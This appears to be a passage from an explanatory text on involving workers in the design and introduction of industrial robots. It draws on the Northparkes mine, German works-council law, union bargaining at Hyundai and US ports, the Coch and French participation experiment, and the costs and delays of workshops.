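An operator at the plant doesn't need to know how a laser scanner works to ask whether the vehicle can sense loose plastic, decide to wait, and communicate that it is waiting.

In one trial, three robotics experts separately described four commercial robots in these terms. They broadly agreed on what the robots could do and that the robots generally don't learn during daily work. They disagreed on borderline cases, such as whether a status light counts as communication and whether picking the next box counts as a decision. I think these disagreements are about more than wording.

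 A worker who hears that a robot "makes decisions" may expect far more than the choice of a box.

In the other trial, 35 students on a robotics course got a 15-minute introduction and then spent 45 minutes applying the framework to robots they were already designing. One group planned a machine for a children's hospital that would portion and warm breast milk, and nurses would check and refill it. All the groups finished without further explanation, and their attention moved from hardware to what the robot and the people around it would do.

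No workers took part in either trial, which is a serious gap in a tool meant for them. Ianniello and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they cannot show the framework improved the students' designs. The framework leaves out technical limits such as how much a robot can lift, so a team could agree on a division of tasks that no available machine can carry out. It looks useful for a first meeting, with an engineer present to say what is realistic.

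At Northparkes, working operators kept a list of faults and improvements they wanted, which the manufacturer's on-site staff passed to the designers. Remotely controlled loaders were hitting the tunnel walls, so the designers used the existing laser scanners to show on the operator's screen how close the walls were. They also removed many fault alarms after constant trivial messages had led an operator to miss a critical one.

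The crews at the Northparkes mine decided much of the work organisation themselves. One person could control four loaders but found it too tiring, and three worked best. Some crews gave each operator three loaders, while others let any of the three operators on shift control any loader, and the mine could then compare the results. The University of Queensland presents Northparkes as a success, partly based on a case study by some of the same researchers, so the example shows what is possible at a willing mine rather than what usually happens.

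### Consultation, joint design and bargaining

The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a scale of participation that runs from no information, through advance information and consultation, to a common decision. Some researchers call advance information alone "pseudo-participation".

In *consultation*, managers ask for opinions and then decide. In *joint design*, workers help produce the solution, usually within a budget and a purpose that managers have set. *Bargaining rights* let workers' representatives withhold their agreement. At the plant, operators might give managers their opinion of the locked menus, help write the access rules, or refuse to accept the vehicles until the rules change. A company can offer a great deal of joint design without bargaining rights, as Northparkes apparently did with its crews, or bargaining rights without joint design.

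German law gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent a workplace's employees, a mix of these powers. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer must inform and consult the council in good time about planned technical equipment and work processes, including the use of AI. For equipment that can monitor people's behaviour or performance, the employer needs the council's agreement. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. When a major change harms employees, the council can usually obtain a plan to compensate them, but it can't forbid the change.

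In a plant like the one that welds frames, a works council would therefore have a strong say over the log that records how fast each operator responds to a vehicle, but mostly a right to be consulted about whether operators may open the fault menus. A skilled council could use its say over the log to negotiate access to the menus.

Unions can also bargain over the machines directly. The current master contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, between the International Longshoremen's Association and the employers' group USMX, runs until 30 September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment if they meet terms on staffing and job protection. The contract protects jobs more clearly than it protects what the work is like. For example, a crane that stacks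 containers by itself and needs a person only for the last part of the move may be dull to operate even if it meets the contract's terms.

In June 2026, 92% of the 39,668 members of Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea backed a strike. Stan (2026) reports in *Hyundai robot strike* that they wanted a veto over robots. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the union planned to use the strike threat to secure job protection before the company deploys Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics.

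In August the union called a partial strike of four hours a day for three days, the first strike by Hyundai workers in a decade (Carscoops, *Hyundai Workers Go On Strike For The First Time In A Decade*, 2026). Robots were only part of the reason. The union's other demands included a monthly pay rise of 149,600 won, against the company's offer of 89,000 (Williams, *Hyundai strike*, 2026). Hyundai settled with the strikers the same month (Carscoops, *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs*, 2026). Because the dispute covered both pay and robots, the vote doesn't show how many members would have gone on strike over robots alone.

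By contrast, Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026) reports that the US car workers' union wants a share of the gains. Unlike a veto, this demand accepts the robots and concerns how the money is shared. Neither a veto nor a share of the gains settles who may repair the robots once they are on the line.

### What participation achieves

The classic experiment took place in an American textile plant and was published by Coch and French in 1948. Operators there often had to change jobs, resented it, and were slow to relearn. The researchers compared groups that faced such a change, and the ILO Encyclopaedia summarises what happened:

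| Say in the new job and piece rate | Output afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Stayed low for the whole first month |
| Through chosen representatives | Back to the old level within a month |
| Everyone took part (two small groups) | Back within days, and higher by the end of the month |

In the group that had no say, 17% of the operators left. Some weeks later, the researchers brought the remaining members back together and let them help design another new job. This time their output recovered as quickly as that of the groups that had taken part before.

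Bartlem and Locke objected in 1981 that the groups differed in more than participation. They had received different explanations and training, the time studies behind their piece rates were different, and they varied in size and in the amount of work available. Operators may have worked harder because they thought their pay rate was fair. The group that had no say at first later recovered, which makes the result more convincing but doesn't remove the objection, since a fairer rate could have come with the second change too.

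Later research mostly supports participation, with exceptions. One review found that short-term participation had no effect on productivity or satisfaction. A British bank explicitly committed to involving users in a new information system, but the users said they had learned little about the changes and had little influence. A mention of participation in a project plan is therefore weak evidence that users took part.

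The economists Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini compared more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. This correlation is evidence against some managers' fear that workers' representatives generally block robots. Representatives may make robots easier to introduce by negotiating training and job security, but representation may also be more common in workplaces that would buy robots anyway. The comparison can't show which explanation is right.

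In Pazell's survey of managers and ergonomists, projects within a highly capable programme, with support from leaders and a routine for evaluating results, were almost six times as likely as others to achieve significant success. The respondents were judging work in their own field, so the size of the difference may partly reflect their enthusiasm. It is still plausible that such programmes help, because a plant that has run similar projects before doesn't have to work out the procedure during the project.

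### Delay, cost and unrepresentative participants

Participation takes time that a project may not have. Suppose the plant's four operators attend six four-hour workshops. At €40 an hour, their time costs €3,840. If the workshops also delay the vehicles by three weeks, and replacing the forklift driver would have saved €1,600 a week, the total rises to €8,640.

By comparison, correcting the password mistake late costs €8,000, and half a year of longer stoppages before the correction, at about €133 a week, adds about €3,470. If the workshops could catch only that error, they would be worth holding only if the chance of catching it was above 75%. If they ran while the buyers were preparing the tender and caused no delay, a one-in-three chance would be enough. The objection about delay is therefore mainly an argument for starting early. It is a serious objection when a company brings in the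 operators after choosing a supplier, because by then they can cause delay but can't change much.

The calculation leaves out errors that participants introduce. Operators may insist on a familiar layout that suits the old machines, or on a control that they then never use. Northparkes gave its operators a sound feed from the loaders, but they left it switched off because the noise annoyed them. Trials are a better way to assess such features than workshop votes.

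Participants may also speak mainly for themselves. People who volunteer tend to be confident and to work day shifts. In the two hospital pharmacies, the assistants took no part in planning for the robot and fared worst. The textile experiment suggests that even chosen representatives do not fully substitute for involving everyone, although the operators who were represented also ran short of material in their first week.

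A small plant can avoid most of these problems by including everyone. A larger one can choose participants by task and shift, replace some of them at each stage, and test the design on people who weren't involved. Elected representatives have a better claim to speak for others than volunteers do, but they answer to their voters, who don't include agency staff, the supplier's technicians or whoever takes the job in five years.

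Workers whose jobs the machine will remove are harder to involve. The forklift driver, for example, has good reason to keep quiet about faults between the store and the robot cells. The plant could offer the driver a job as an operator, in writing, before the analysis begins. Keeping the driver on would use up part of the €1,600 a week the vehicles were supposed to save, so senior managers would have to agree to the offer when they set the savings target.
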